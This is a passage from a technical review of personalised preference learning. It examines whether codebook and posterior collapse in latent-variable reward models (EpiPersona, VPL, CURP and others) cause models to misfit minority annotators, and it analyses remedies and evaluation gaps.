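| EpiPersona-B | 60.2 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |

EpiPersona-B did best in all four cases, but the margins of error are about 1.8 points on PRISM and 5 to 6 on Arena. On PRISM, its lead over the single-reward model was 3.7 points with the smaller Llama model and 1.4 with the larger.

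The researchers also removed the codebook from EpiPersona-A. Accuracy fell from 59.4% to 57.6% on PRISM and from 66.1% to 62.7% on Arena. The codebook probably helps, but the evidence is thin because the margins of error overlap here too. When the current conversation was unlike the person's earlier ones, the system's accuracy fell by about 4 points, compared with 14 and 18 for two text-based methods. This fits the claim that the codes capture something lasting about people.

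EpiPersona has three defences against dead codes. It starts the codes at the cluster centres of the encoder's outputs, and it resets any code whose moving count of selections falls below 1. It also adds a diversity loss. For each window w, the system computes a soft assignment over all P codes, based on the cosine similarity between the window and each code, and then averages these assignments over n windows:

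$$a_c(w) = \frac{e^{\cos(w,\,e_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\cos(w,\,e_{c'})/\tau}}, \qquad \bar p_c = \frac1n \sum_w a_c(w), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sum_{c=1}^{P} \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$$

This loss is the negative entropy of the average assignment, so it is lowest when the average is spread evenly over all the codes. Its gradient updates only the encoder, not the codes. Not every preference codebook is trained with such a term. *Discrete Preference Learning for Personalized Multimodal Generation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns preferences inferred from users' clicks and views into codes, and its training loss has no term that rewards code usage.

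The next table shows how usage changed when the EpiPersona team removed the diversity loss. The numbers of codes are calculated from the percentages.

| Codebook size | Without the diversity loss | With the diversity loss |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | often below 25% (32 codes) | above 50% (64 codes) |
| 256 | often below 10% (26 codes) | above 30% (77 codes) |

Usage also fluctuated much more without the loss. Its standard deviation over four consecutive training steps reached 30 percentage points with 128 codes and about 20 with 256, compared with less than 10 with the loss. Usage repeatedly collapsed and then recovered, and the reset rule may explain the recoveries. The comparison shows that the loss keeps codes in use, but not whether it improves predictions for any user, because the team reports no accuracy results for it.

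### Does usage reflect how diverse people are?

In other runs, codebooks of 32 and 64 codes stayed almost fully in use, while larger ones settled at a lower percentage of codes in use. EpiPersona interprets this as the codebook adapting to the "intrinsic preference diversity" of the data. On this view, a large codebook has idle codes because people don't differ in that many ways. According to the main text, the number of active codes converges to a similar range whatever the size of the codebook.

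The team's own results make this hard to accept. A codebook of 32 can have at most 32 active codes, while the codebook of 256 kept at least 77 active when trained with the diversity loss. Without the loss, it often fell to 26 or fewer. The annotators and their choices were the same either way, so the training method must have a large effect on the number of active codes.

Experiments with image models show that a stable number of active codes doesn't always reflect how many codes the data can use. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu and colleagues trained several methods on a dataset of celebrity faces. One of them, VQGAN-FC, used about 42 codes out of 64, about 31 out of 1,024 and fewer than 45 out of 8,912. Other methods used all 8,912 codes on the same faces and reconstructed them much better. The best scored 13.7 on rFID, a measure of how far reconstructed images differ from real ones, compared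 with 26.0 for VQGAN-FC.

EpiPersona's reset rule may itself limit how many codes stay in use. The moving counts of all the codes add up to roughly the number of windows in an update. If an update covers 60 windows, at most about 60 codes can stay above the reset threshold of 1 for long, however diverse the annotators are.

It is also unclear whether the codes represent preferences. The researchers compared the sets of codes that 45 randomly chosen users received. Early in training, the sets had almost nothing in common. Later, some clusters of users with similar sets appeared, which the researchers interpret as groups with shared preferences. But the encoder receives the whole conversation as well as the choice, so people who discussed the same subject could also end up with similar codes. One could test this by reversing users' choices while keeping their conversations the same, as Kim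 and Kim did for Variational Preference Learning, and checking whether the codes change.

### Spare capacity and hidden merging

Unused codes matter only if the codes still in use can't make the necessary distinctions. Separating one minority type from the majority takes two codes, so even 26 active codes are plenty, especially since EpiPersona describes each person with a set of them. Much of a large preference codebook may therefore be spare capacity, which fits the accuracy results. On PRISM, EpiPersona's accuracy varied by no more than 0.5% across codebooks of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 codes. Latent Preference Coding was also fairly insensitive to very large codebooks, though its accuracy declined gradually beyond 64 codes.

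However, stable average accuracy doesn't show that the model still captures minority preferences. If a minority type with a 5% share disagrees with the majority on one pair in ten, getting all of its disputed choices wrong instead of right would lower overall accuracy by only half a percentage point (0.05 × 0.10). A small codebook could therefore merge the type with the majority without changing accuracy by more than the team observed. The paper doesn't break down any of its results by preference type. PRISM records people's backgrounds and stated preferences, so researchers could at least compare accuracy across groups with different backgrounds or stated preferences.

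High usage gives no better assurance. With 64 equally used codes, if the model separates the types, the same 5% minority fills about three codes of its own. If the model merges them completely, the minority makes up 5% of the people assigned to each code. Usage is 100% in both cases, and so is code perplexity as a share of the codebook. Usage can be even less informative than perplexity. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) counts a code as used if at least one input selects it, so a codebook can be fully used while one code takes nearly every input.

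An image model can use every code in its codebook and still perform very poorly. One model in *Beyond Stationarity* used all 64 of its codes and had an rFID of 159 (lower is better). Three others that also used all 64 had an rFID of about 23, and VQGAN-FC, which left about a third of its codes unused, had 24.

The diversity loss goes down when windows spread over more codes, whether the spread reflects differences in people's values, writing style or topic. The paper defines the loss with an average over a single user's windows. Taken literally, this pushes each person's record to cover many codes rather than pushing different people onto different codes. The implementation may average over a batch instead, but each processor handled only two examples at a time, so the average would include few people.

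The loss is also a poor measure of actual usage. Suppose every window matches one of 256 codes exactly and is at right angles to the other 255. All selections go to that one code. At the paper's temperature of τ = 0.5, though, the code gets only

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 255} \approx 2.8\%$$

of the soft assignment, and the entropy is 5.51 nats out of a possible 5.55. The loss is almost at its minimum even though the codebook has completely collapsed. In practice the term did raise usage, but a low value doesn't show that codes are in use.

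The reset rule could harm a rare type. In updates of 60 windows, a type that supplies 1% of the windows would use its code 0.6 times per update on average, below the threshold. The system would then reset that code even if it represented the type perfectly. The paper doesn't specify where a reset code goes. SoundStream moves it to a randomly chosen vector from the current batch. If EpiPersona does the same, that vector would usually come from a majority annotator, and the rule would keep more codes in use by taking them from small groups. Whether this happened in EpiPersona is unknown, because nobody has tracked the codes of a known minority during training.

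### Does a discrete latent variable resist posterior collapse?

Van den Oord and colleagues presented the VQ-VAE as a way to avoid posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores the latent variable. Later papers repeated the idea. For example, *Character-Centric Story Visualization via Visual Planning and Token Alignment* (2022) describes discrete codes as helping to reduce the problem.

The argument concerns the information penalty in the ELBO. A VQ-VAE's encoder puts all its probability on one code, and the prior during training is fixed at 1/K for each of the K codes. The penalty is therefore

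$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = 1 \cdot \ln\frac{1}{1/K} = \ln K$$

for every input. With 512 codes this is 6.24 nats, whatever the encoder does. In an ordinary model, the encoder can lower the penalty by giving up information and returning the prior. In a VQ-VAE it can't, so van den Oord and colleagues drop the constant term from training.

This removes one cause of collapse but leaves others. An encoder that gives every annotator the same code incurs the same penalty, ln K, as one that separates them perfectly, so the penalty neither encourages nor discourages collapse. Variational Preference Learning collapsed in Kim and Kim's experiments even when the penalty was extremely small, so removing it might not have helped.

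The VQ-VAE's protection also depends on details that some discrete models lack. Latent Preference Coding spreads its probability over several codes and learns its prior from the prompt, so its penalty varies and can still favor an encoder that discards information. EpiPersona selects a single code for each window and has no such penalty, so the original argument fits it better.

A discrete model with a varying penalty has collapsed in practice. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) builds simplified models of control tasks so that software can verify the behaviour of trained agents. Its encoder turns each situation into 9 to 16 bits, depending on the model, which allows at least 512 latent states. In CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the encoder ended up using only two of these states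 when training sampled past experience uniformly at random. Two states can still carry one bit of information, so this is closer to codebook collapse than to complete posterior collapse.

Delgrange and colleagues also saw complete collapse. Their latent space shrank to a single combination of state and action after a few training steps unless they started the penalty at zero, added a bonus for using many latent states, and then phased in the normal objective.

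More frequent replay of experience from rarely used latent states kept more states in use. The equivalent for preference data would be to sample annotators with rare codes more often. But the sampling depends on the codes the encoder has already assigned, so a minority that shares the majority's code would get no extra weight.

Van den Oord and colleagues' evidence comes from a demanding test on images. They paired the codes with a powerful decoder, which usually leads ordinary models to ignore the latent variable, and compressed each frame of a simulated 3D environment to three codes, or 27 bits. The reconstructions kept much of the original layout, so the decoder was clearly using the codes. But the codes were the decoder's only information about which frame to reconstruct. A preference model's decoder can predict most choices from the prompt and responses alone, so it gains much less from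 using the codes.

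## Do annotators with minority preferences lose out in trained models?

Trained models usually predict minority preferences much less accurately than majority ones, and adding a latent variable doesn't reliably help. On one benchmark, a single-reward model and Variational Preference Learning (VPL) each predicted only about 31% of minority users' choices correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. But those users were simulated, and no published study appears to link a lost latent code to a measured loss for a real minority. In real data, it is also hard to tell how many rare choices reflect preferences rather than mistakes.

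### Latent variables and simulated minorities

The 31% result comes from *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which tested several reward models on two benchmarks, DSP and Personal-LLM. In DSP, each user has one of five preference types. Two types make up 60% and 25% of users, and the three minority types make up 5% each. Personal-LLM simulates users by blending the scores of existing reward models. Its minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support in the population.

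The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly. P-RLHF, from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), learns a separate vector for each known user. The last row is a model trained first on everyone's data and then further on minority data alone.

| Model | DSP, minority | DSP, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority |
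|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reward model | 31.5 | 78.8 | 56.7 | 87.9 |
| VPL | 30.9 | 77.2 | 50.3 | 86.7 |
| P-RLHF | 69.7 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 89.3 |
| Minority specialist | 82.7 | 49.4 | 86.7 | 74.5 |

At 31% accuracy, the model usually predicts the opposite of what minority users choose, as it would if it applied the majority's preferences to them. The minority preferences were learnable, since the specialist reached 82.7%. P-RLHF's 69.7% shows that a single model can learn them without losing accuracy for the majority, although P-RLHF has an advantage over VPL because it stores a vector for each user instead of inferring one from a few choices.

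On DSP, VPL was within two points of the single-reward model for both groups, as we would expect if it had stopped using its latent variable. It could also have kept the variable active but merged the minority types with the majority. Zhao and colleagues favour the broader explanation that common preferences dominate the loss because they contribute more training examples and more consistent ones. Their main experiments don't measure whether VPL's latent variable was active, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

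VPL did 6 points worse than the single-reward model for the Personal-LLM minority, which collapse alone wouldn't explain. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 300 minority choices, which would give each accuracy a standard error of about 3 points, so some of that gap may be chance. Across all Personal-LLM users, accuracy rose with support for a user's preferences almost as steeply under VPL as under the single-reward model (slopes of 0.74 and 0.77).

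Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, also list VPL among the methods that fail minority users. They define a minority user as someone who agrees with the majority vote on fewer than half of all pairs. Their example is one of eight simulated users in Personal-LLM, who agreed with the majority vote on 33% of pairs. A single-reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, a model trained only on that user's data succeeded, and P-RLHF succeeded in part. However, training models on individual users' data lowered scores on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%.

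The same study included five real annotators, who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. On 49% of pairs, at least one of them disagreed with the others, but each agreed with the majority vote on 81–87% of pairs, so none counted as a minority user. This definition is so strict that it would exclude a minority type that differs from the majority on one pair in ten, because that type would agree with the majority vote about 90% of the time.

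### What ordinary training does to the rarest answer

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, tracked what happens to minority data during DPO training. They had GPT-3.5 turn international survey questions and answers into short dialogues, then built preference pairs so that each answer's frequency among the chosen responses matched the share of people in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa who gave it. Majority data are the pairs whose chosen response expresses the most common answer, and minority data are those whose chosen response expresses the least common one.

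The team measured the reward margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. It is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly. With both GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, the margin rose for majority data but stayed negative and kept falling for minority data.

Part of the minority's disadvantage comes from giving each response one score for everybody. When the two groups disagree on a pair, the minority's margin is the majority's with the sign reversed, so training can't improve one without worsening the other.

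*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* makes a related point about choice probabilities. If a minority has share p, a model that fits the population average is off by

$$|P - P_{\text{min}}| = (1-p)\,|P_{\text{maj}} - P_{\text{min}}|, \qquad |P - P_{\text{maj}}| = p\,|P_{\text{maj}} - P_{\text{min}}|$$

Suppose majority annotators choose A 90% of the time and minority annotators choose it 10% of the time. With a 20% minority, a shared model that learns the average predicts 74%, which is 16 points off for the majority and 64 points off for the minority. With a 5% minority, the errors are 4 and 76 points. As the minority shrinks, the shared model fits it worse and fits the majority better.

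Yao and colleagues' remedy, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), makes the model state a "belief" before it responds. A belief is a degree of agreement with some position, chosen from six classes. The probability of a response y to a prompt x becomes

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\; p(y \mid b, x)$$

One part of GDPO's loss trains the model to produce each belief as often as people in the survey hold it. The other part is DPO with the chosen response's belief added to the prompt. Two people with opposite preferences then supply training data for different beliefs, so their preference pairs no longer cancel out. Under GDPO, reward margins rose for both majority and minority data.

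GDPO also matched the survey's distribution of beliefs more closely. For Pythia-2.8B, the distance between the model's distribution and the survey's, where 0 means identical, was 0.12–0.14 after supervised fine-tuning, the usual step before preference training. DPO raised the distance to 0.33–0.39, while GDPO lowered it to 0.07–0.09. GDPO also came closest to the real distribution in a test on Amazon film reviews, where the belief was the reviewer's rating from 1 to 5.

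These results don't show that GDPO serves minority annotators. The model samples its belief from the population's distribution and has no information about who is asking. If 8% of people think the European Union is doing a very bad job on climate change, a perfectly calibrated model gives that answer 8% of the time, whether or not the person asking holds that view. As in *VISTA*, the minority here is a rare answer to one question rather than a preference type.

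Even after generating a belief, the model often gave a response that didn't express it. GPT-4o classified Pythia-2.8B's response as expressing the stated belief in only 57–59% of cases under GDPO, compared with 39–47% under DPO. GDPO takes beliefs from labels in the training data. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring them as latent variables in future work, which would remove the need for labels but make collapse possible.

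### Real annotators, grouped by background

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) studied real people's choices in two large datasets, PRISM (1,500 people, also used in EpiPersona) and Community Alignment. They first trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary DPO and compared its preference margins across annotators' education levels. The margin is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the other response. In both datasets, education groups with few annotators tended to have lower margins than the average over all examples. That average hides the difference because small groups contribute few examples to it.

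The groups in this comparison are demographic. People with the same level of education can disagree, and a preference type can include people from every education group. The result therefore shows that the model fits some small groups of real people worse, but it doesn't show that these groups share a preference that the model fails to capture.

MixDPO does have a latent variable, but the variable represents how strong a preference is. DPO assumes that every choice is equally sensitive to the gap Δ between two responses, which is measured in log-probability relative to the reference model. MixDPO replaces the fixed sensitivity with a random one, s, and learns its distribution:

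$$P(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma(s\,\Delta)\big], \qquad s > 0$$

Because s is always positive, the formula gives A more than 50% whenever Δ is positive. It can represent people who barely prefer A, but not a group that prefers B. The paper acknowledges that it models variation in the strength of preferences, not their direction.

The formula may even weaken the influence of people who consistently disagree with the majority. For example, a choice might contradict the model by a gap of 50, which is 5 points on DPO's reward scale at the usual sensitivity of 0.1. With the starting distribution that the paper uses for one version of MixDPO, the formula implies that this choice has less than a third of the influence on the gap that it would have under DPO.

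MixDPO raised the average margin on PRISM across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. But a margin has no upper limit, so its average can rise because the model becomes more confident about pairs it already ranks correctly. Imai and colleagues don't report how many of each group's pairs the model ranks correctly.

They also used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with those of a model that had no preference training. On PRISM with Pythia-2.8B, DPO won 51.1% of comparisons and the two versions of MixDPO won 59.6% and 62.3%. An appendix gives 58.7%, 61.0% and 64.0% for what appear to be the same settings, which would cut the largest gain over DPO from about 11 points to 5.

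*A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) found that modelling disagreement about toxic language can help real groups. It trained a classifier with separate representations for the annotators' demographic groups and for the groups that the messages targeted. This narrowed the accuracy gap between groups, although the training objective didn't include fairness. However, the demographic groups were labelled in advance, and judging whether a message is hateful is a different task from choosing between chatbot responses.

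### Errors that drift towards popular choices

A low accuracy for minority users doesn't show where the errors go. Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer (2026), in *PrefMoE*, counted errors that favour popular preferences separately from other errors. They studied models that answer questions about images for a particular user, such as whether the user would enjoy the activity in a photograph. They use "group preference collapse" for a tendency to replace the user's own preferences with more popular ones. Their score is

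$$\text{Collapse} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}} \hat y_i \; \mathbb{1}\big[\text{pop}(p_i) > \text{pop}(p_i^*)\big]$$

The set O contains yes/no questions about things the user does not prefer. ŷ is 1 if the model wrongly predicts that the user prefers item p, and pop is the number of users who prefer an item. An error counts only if p is more popular than p*, a preference the user really has in the same category. For example, if a user likes hiking and the model wrongly predicts that they like yoga, the error counts only if yoga is more popular than hiking.

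The test set covers 50 users and five categories, including travel and fashion. It is a revised version of a benchmark from *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which most of the people are film characters and the benchmark's creators assigned their likes and dislikes. The minority preferences are therefore invented, although human judges checked the revised labels.

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model in full. Even with the user's preferences described in the prompt, it answered 44.13% of preference questions correctly and had a collapse score of 34.25%. Their own method, PrefMoE, answered 67.33% correctly and had a collapse score of 12.33%. The collapse scores fit a set of 219 questions about things users don't prefer, so collapse errors fell from about 75 to 27.

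The collapse score can mislead on its own. A model that always answers "no" would get a perfect score of zero, and a model that tends to answer "yes" would score badly even if it didn't particularly favour popular choices. The rise in accuracy makes it unlikely that PrefMoE improved only by answering "no" more often.

PrefMoE represents a user's preferences in each category as a prototype plus a residual:

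$$z_{i,f} = \bar z_f + \Delta_{i,f}$$

The prototype z̄ is the average over all users for category f, and the residual Δ is a learned vector for how user i differs from it. Unlike PAL's prototypes, which represent different kinds of preference, this one represents only the average user. Each user has their own residual, so a user with unusual tastes doesn't need to share a code with anyone. This is possible because the model stores a vector for each of the 50 users, all of whom appear in the training data.

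Several loss terms are meant to keep the residuals informative. One gives extra weight to rare preferences. Another compares real users with artificial ones made by combining different people's preferences. A third penalizes overlap between the residuals and the prototype, and among the residuals themselves. A router sets how much each part of the user's representation affects the answer to a given question.

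Lyu and colleagues added the parts one at a time, always in the same order.

| Model | Preference accuracy (%) | Collapse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| User vector only | 41.20 | 60.27 |
| + profile from pictures and text | 57.00 | 33.33 |
| + extra weight for rare preferences | 61.33 | 32.88 |
| + artificial users | 62.53 | 22.83 |
| + less overlap between residuals | 64.67 | 14.57 |
| + router | 67.33 | 12.33 |

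The user's profile, which describes their identity and appearance, produced the largest improvement in both accuracy and collapse. The term designed to protect rare preferences raised accuracy by 4.3 points but lowered collapse by only 0.45 points, or about one question in 219. The artificial users and the overlap penalty account for most of the later fall in collapse. Adding the components in a different order might have changed their measured contributions, and the ablation has no separate results for rare preferences.

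In a separate breakdown by how common each preference was, accuracy on preferences shared by at most four of the 50 users rose from 28% under full fine-tuning to 53% under PrefMoE. Accuracy on those shared by at least nine users rose from 50% to 73%, so the gap between the two groups hardly changed, from 22 points to 20. Among wrong answers about rare preferences, the share that counted as collapse changed much more, falling from 84% to 32%.

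Lyu and colleagues caution that their method relies on explicit, clearly described preferences, which real annotators seldom provide.

### The missing link between codes and people

The studies use "minority" in different senses, and few of them combine real people with a latent variable that could represent a preference type.

| Study | Latent variable for types? | Real people? | Meaning of "minority" |
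|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, in VPL | No | Types with 5% shares, or the 15% of users with the least support |
| Dong and colleagues | Yes, in VPL | Only in the summary data, which had no minority user | User who agrees with the majority vote less than half the time |
| Yao and colleagues | No, beliefs are labelled | Real survey shares and film reviews, but artificial dialogues | Least common answer |
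| Imai and colleagues | No, only for strength | Yes | Small demographic group |
| Lyu and colleagues | No, a stored vector per user | No | Preference held by at most four of 50 users |

None of these experiments uses a codebook, and none follows a minority type's latent representation during training. EpiPersona has both a codebook and real annotators, but it doesn't report accuracy for minority types. To link collapse to worse predictions for minority annotators, researchers would need a group of real annotators who consistently differ from the majority, and a model that gives the group its own code in some training runs but not in others. They could then compare how well the model predicts the group's choices on new pairs with and without that code.

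Until someone does this, the claim that lost codes hurt real minorities combines two separate findings, that latent variables can go unused and that models often fit minorities badly. The single-reward results show that the second can happen without the first, since those models fit minorities badly but have no codes.

### Minority preference or mistake?

*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that rare choices in training data for image generators often do harm, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as preferences a model should learn. The paper attributes some rare labels to annotators who were careless or misunderstood the task, and others to unusual but legitimate tastes. When the researchers asked 25 people which of two images was better, 18 chose one and seven chose the other.

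One experiment reversed a random share of the choices in the Pick-a-Pic dataset to simulate rare labels, then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on the altered data with DPO. The generator's average score from ImageReward, a model that predicts people's ratings of images, fell from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.00 with 20% reversed and −0.05 with 30% reversed. The score before any preference training was −0.15, so reversing 20% of the labels removed about half of the gain from training.

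Their method, Adaptive-DPO, reduces the influence of suspicious labels. It compares several versions of the model from different points in training and computes

$$u = c \cdot v, \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{1}{1 + k\,u}$$

Here c is high when the versions disagree on average with the recorded choice, and v is the variance of their predictions. With k = 10, the value used for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a label with u = 0.1 counts half as much as usual. A second adjustment pushes the model to be more confident about labels that look like majority choices.

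Giving less weight to unusual labels, as Adaptive-DPO does, improves images by the standard measures. Adaptive-DPO raised the ImageReward score from 0.00 to 0.34 with 20% of labels reversed, and from 0.16 to 0.43 with the original labels. It also did better than replacing each label with a majority vote among the human choice and four scoring models, which reached 0.32.

But those measures model what people like in general, so they can't show whether the labels were mistakes. Even if every rare label were a sincere preference, a method that ignored them could raise the average score. The test with reversed labels is limited because random reversals are errors by construction, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels may be distributed differently.

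The paper calls c "intra-annotator confidence" and v "inter-annotator stability", but both compare versions of the model rather than people. The method doesn't use annotators' identities, so it gives the same weight to a careless click and a considered choice that fit the model equally badly. Shirali and colleagues prove that without annotator information, no method that minimises an average loss over the data can reliably estimate how much people differ in their rewards, even with unlimited data.

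*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that disagreement between annotators reflects real diversity, not labelling noise. It cites earlier work showing that models mispredict minority annotators even when they capture the majority's preferences well. Evidence from *Diverging Preferences* also suggests that errors are not the main cause of disagreement in text data, though any particular rare choice may still not reflect the annotator's real preference.

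### What repeated choices can settle

Saravanan and colleagues proved that repeated questions can show how much of a population's disagreement is lasting. Repeated questions can also help to tell whether one person's rare choice was a preference or an error. Suppose again that a minority type with a 5% share prefers B to A, everyone else prefers A, and everybody makes a random error 10% of the time. The table shows the probability that someone who has chosen B every time prefers it, with a 1% minority for comparison.

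| Times the person chose B | Minority share 5% | Minority share 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 32% | 8% |
| 2 out of 2 | 81% | 45% |
| 3 out of 3 | 97% | 88% |

In this example, a filter that discards single rare choices would therefore remove mostly errors, but it would also remove most of what the minority contributed. Two or three answers from each person are usually enough to distinguish errors from minority preferences.

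The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but some aren't. An annotator who misreads the instructions may give the same wrong answer every time, and so may one who always picks the response on the left. Swapping the positions of the responses would expose the habit of picking the left one, but to detect a misreading, researchers would have to explain the task again or ask for the annotator's reasons.

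Inconsistent answers are also ambiguous, because someone who changes their answer may be careless, nearly indifferent or reacting to a change in circumstances. Dong and colleagues point to research showing that people's answers are less stable when they don't feel strongly about the subject, and may be less stable when the responses are similar.

To show that a preference type exists, researchers need to find that people who share one unusual choice also tend to share others. Repeated answers to one question can't show this, because seven people might reliably prefer the same image for seven different reasons and agree on nothing else. Researchers could test for types without repeating any questions, by grouping annotators on half of their choices and checking whether the groups predict the other half.

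Few preference datasets contain the repeated judgments needed to measure an annotator's consistency. Dong and colleagues could not measure it for their real annotators, though they think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their simulated users are perfectly consistent by design, as are those in many experiments on latent preference models. A rare choice in such data is never a mistake, so these experiments can't show whether a model would treat a real minority's choices as noise.

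## Do the remedies protect minorities or only keep codes in use?

Remedies that keep codes in use work well in image and audio models, but nobody appears to have tested whether they give a minority type its own code. Methods that train for the worst-off group address minorities more directly. But someone has to label the groups first, or a clustering step has to find them, and these methods don't protect a minority that has merged with the majority.

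The table sorts the remedies by what they act on.

| Acts on | Examples | Failure it can address | How a minority can still lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code usage | Restarting idle codes, fixed grids, usage losses, equal-sized clusters | Codebook collapse | The codes in use may not separate the minority |
| Information in the latent variable | A lighter penalty, SPL's guidance loss and flow | Posterior collapse | The information may concern other differences between people |
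| Weight given to small groups | Extra weight for rare choices, training for the worst-off group | A policy that neglects a known type | A merged type has no weight of its own to raise |
| Data collected | More choices per person, rankings of three or more responses | Merging, and posterior collapse when choices reveal too little | Training may fail to use the data |

### Keeping every code in use

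The simplest repair is the restart used in *Jukebox* (2020), which moves an unused code to a randomly chosen encoder output from the current batch. This can give a minority its own code again if the encoder still separates its members from everyone else. But each reset is more likely to pick an output from the majority. If minority annotators supply 5% of the outputs, it takes 14 resets to have an even chance of picking at least one of theirs, and at 1% it takes 69.

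Finite scalar quantization gets rid of learned codes altogether. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, shrink the encoder's output to a few numbers, usually fewer than ten, and round each one to a fixed set of levels. For an odd number of levels L, the rule is

$$\hat z_i = \text{round}\big(\lfloor L/2 \rfloor \tanh(z_i)\big)$$

Three numbers with three levels each give 3³ = 27 possible codes. One recommended setting, with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels, gives 1,000. The codes are fixed points on a grid, so they can't drift or go stale. In the earlier example, the encoder's outputs shift while a rare type's code stays behind. A fixed grid with a point at every whole number would still give the two groups different codes.

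A fixed grid keeps almost all the codes in use without any extra loss terms, but this had little effect on image quality in one direct comparison. An image generator with ordinary learned codes used 81% of them and scored 4.51 on a quality measure where lower is better. The same generator with a fixed grid used 100% and scored 4.53.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer*, keep the codebook but change how its codes are updated. Their method, SimVQ, fills a matrix C with random codes, freezes it, and trains a single square matrix W. The model uses the rows of CW as its codes, so when any selected code changes W, the whole codebook moves. With 65,536 codes, usage on ImageNet rose from 1.4% to 100%, and the reconstruction error (rFID) fell from 3.74 to 2.24. SimVQ also kept usage high in an outside test, reported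 in *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026), on a system for sharing sensor data between vehicles. With 1,024 ordinary codes, only four were still receiving significant updates by epoch 11.

Moving the codes together helps a rare type by updating its code even when a batch contains none of its members, but the majority's data then determine where the code moves.

*Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) lists further remedies, such as penalizing uneven code usage and looking up codes in fewer dimensions. These all prevent codes from going unused, but none adds a training incentive to separate two kinds of people. In the earlier worked case, a separate code for a 5% minority lowered the loss by only about 0.3%.

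### CURP's balanced codebooks

*CURP* combines several remedies meant to keep codes in use and applies them to data about people. A frozen encoder turns each item in a user's history, such as a film description or an article they wrote, into a vector. The method cuts the vector into four parts and replaces each part with the nearest of 1,000 codes. Two small networks summarise the user's codes, one with attention to the current request and one without. A 7-billion-parameter language model receives both summaries and the request.

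To start the codebooks, CURP runs balanced k-means on 100,000 history items. Ordinary k-means puts each item with the nearest cluster centre, whereas the balanced version also forces the clusters to be equal in size, so each code starts with about 100 items. Training then adds two losses. The diversity loss pushes the two closest codes apart. The usage loss combines the variance of the usage counts, the share of codes that a batch leaves unused, and the shortfall in entropy:

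$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{usage}} = \text{Var}(n_k) + \Big(1 - \frac{|\{k: n_k>0\}|}{K}\Big) + \Big(1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln K}\Big)$$

Here n_k is the number of times a batch selects code k, and p is the resulting distribution. Small movements of the codes don't change these hard counts, so the loss gives a training signal only if the implementation smooths them. An and Du warn more generally that soft constraints of this kind may fail silently.

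Random starting positions led to extremely low code usage, while the full recipe led to high usage and many distinct combinations of codes. But the good predictions did not come from the codebook, as the following results show. ROUGE-1, the score for generated headlines, measures their word overlap with the real ones.

| Model | Film tags, accuracy (%) | Product ratings, mean error | News headlines, ROUGE-1 |
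|---|---|---|---|
| One learned prompt shared by all users | 35.1 | 0.524 | 0.108 |
| Best rival personalised method | 58.7 | 0.258 | 0.191 |
| CURP | 62.9 | 0.276 | 0.194 |
| CURP without codes | 63.4 | 0.275 | 0.198 |
| CURP without the request-specific summary | 47.4 | 0.290 | 0.191 |
| CURP without the long-term summary | 53.9 | 0.287 | 0.188 |

Feeding the continuous vectors directly to the summarising networks improved six of eight reported scores, left one unchanged and worsened one. The paper's main argument for the codes is that, with them, CURP's output changes less when someone rewords a user's history.

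A well-used codebook can still merge people who disagree, as one of the paper's examples shows. Two users tagged the same film, one as "dystopia" and the other as "thought-provoking". Both items received identical codes because the film's description was the same. The paper presents this as a success because the codes capture content rather than "user-specific label noise". But for a preference model, the difference between the two tags is the information that matters. CURP's accuracy on film tags shows that its summaries carry some information about users, but that information may come largely from which films are in their histories.

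No experiment in the paper involves a minority type. The balancing also applies to history items rather than users, so a user with 200 items counts twenty times as much as a user with ten.

### How equal clusters can outvote a minority

Balancing people instead of items wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose a method sorts 90 majority annotators and 10 minority annotators into two clusters of 50, so both codes are used equally. Even if all the minority annotators land in the same cluster, majority annotators outnumber them 40 to 10, and a reward model trained on that cluster learns the majority's preference.

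With K equal clusters and a minority share p, the largest share the minority can have in any cluster is pK, up to 100%. For a 10% minority, that is 20% with two clusters, 50% with five and 100% with ten. A 1% minority needs a hundred clusters to have one to itself. CURP's 1,000 codes would be enough for quite small groups, so equal sizes are a serious problem mainly for methods with only a few clusters. But more clusters also mean less data for each one. With ten clusters, the ten people in the minority's cluster would have to supply all the data for its reward model.

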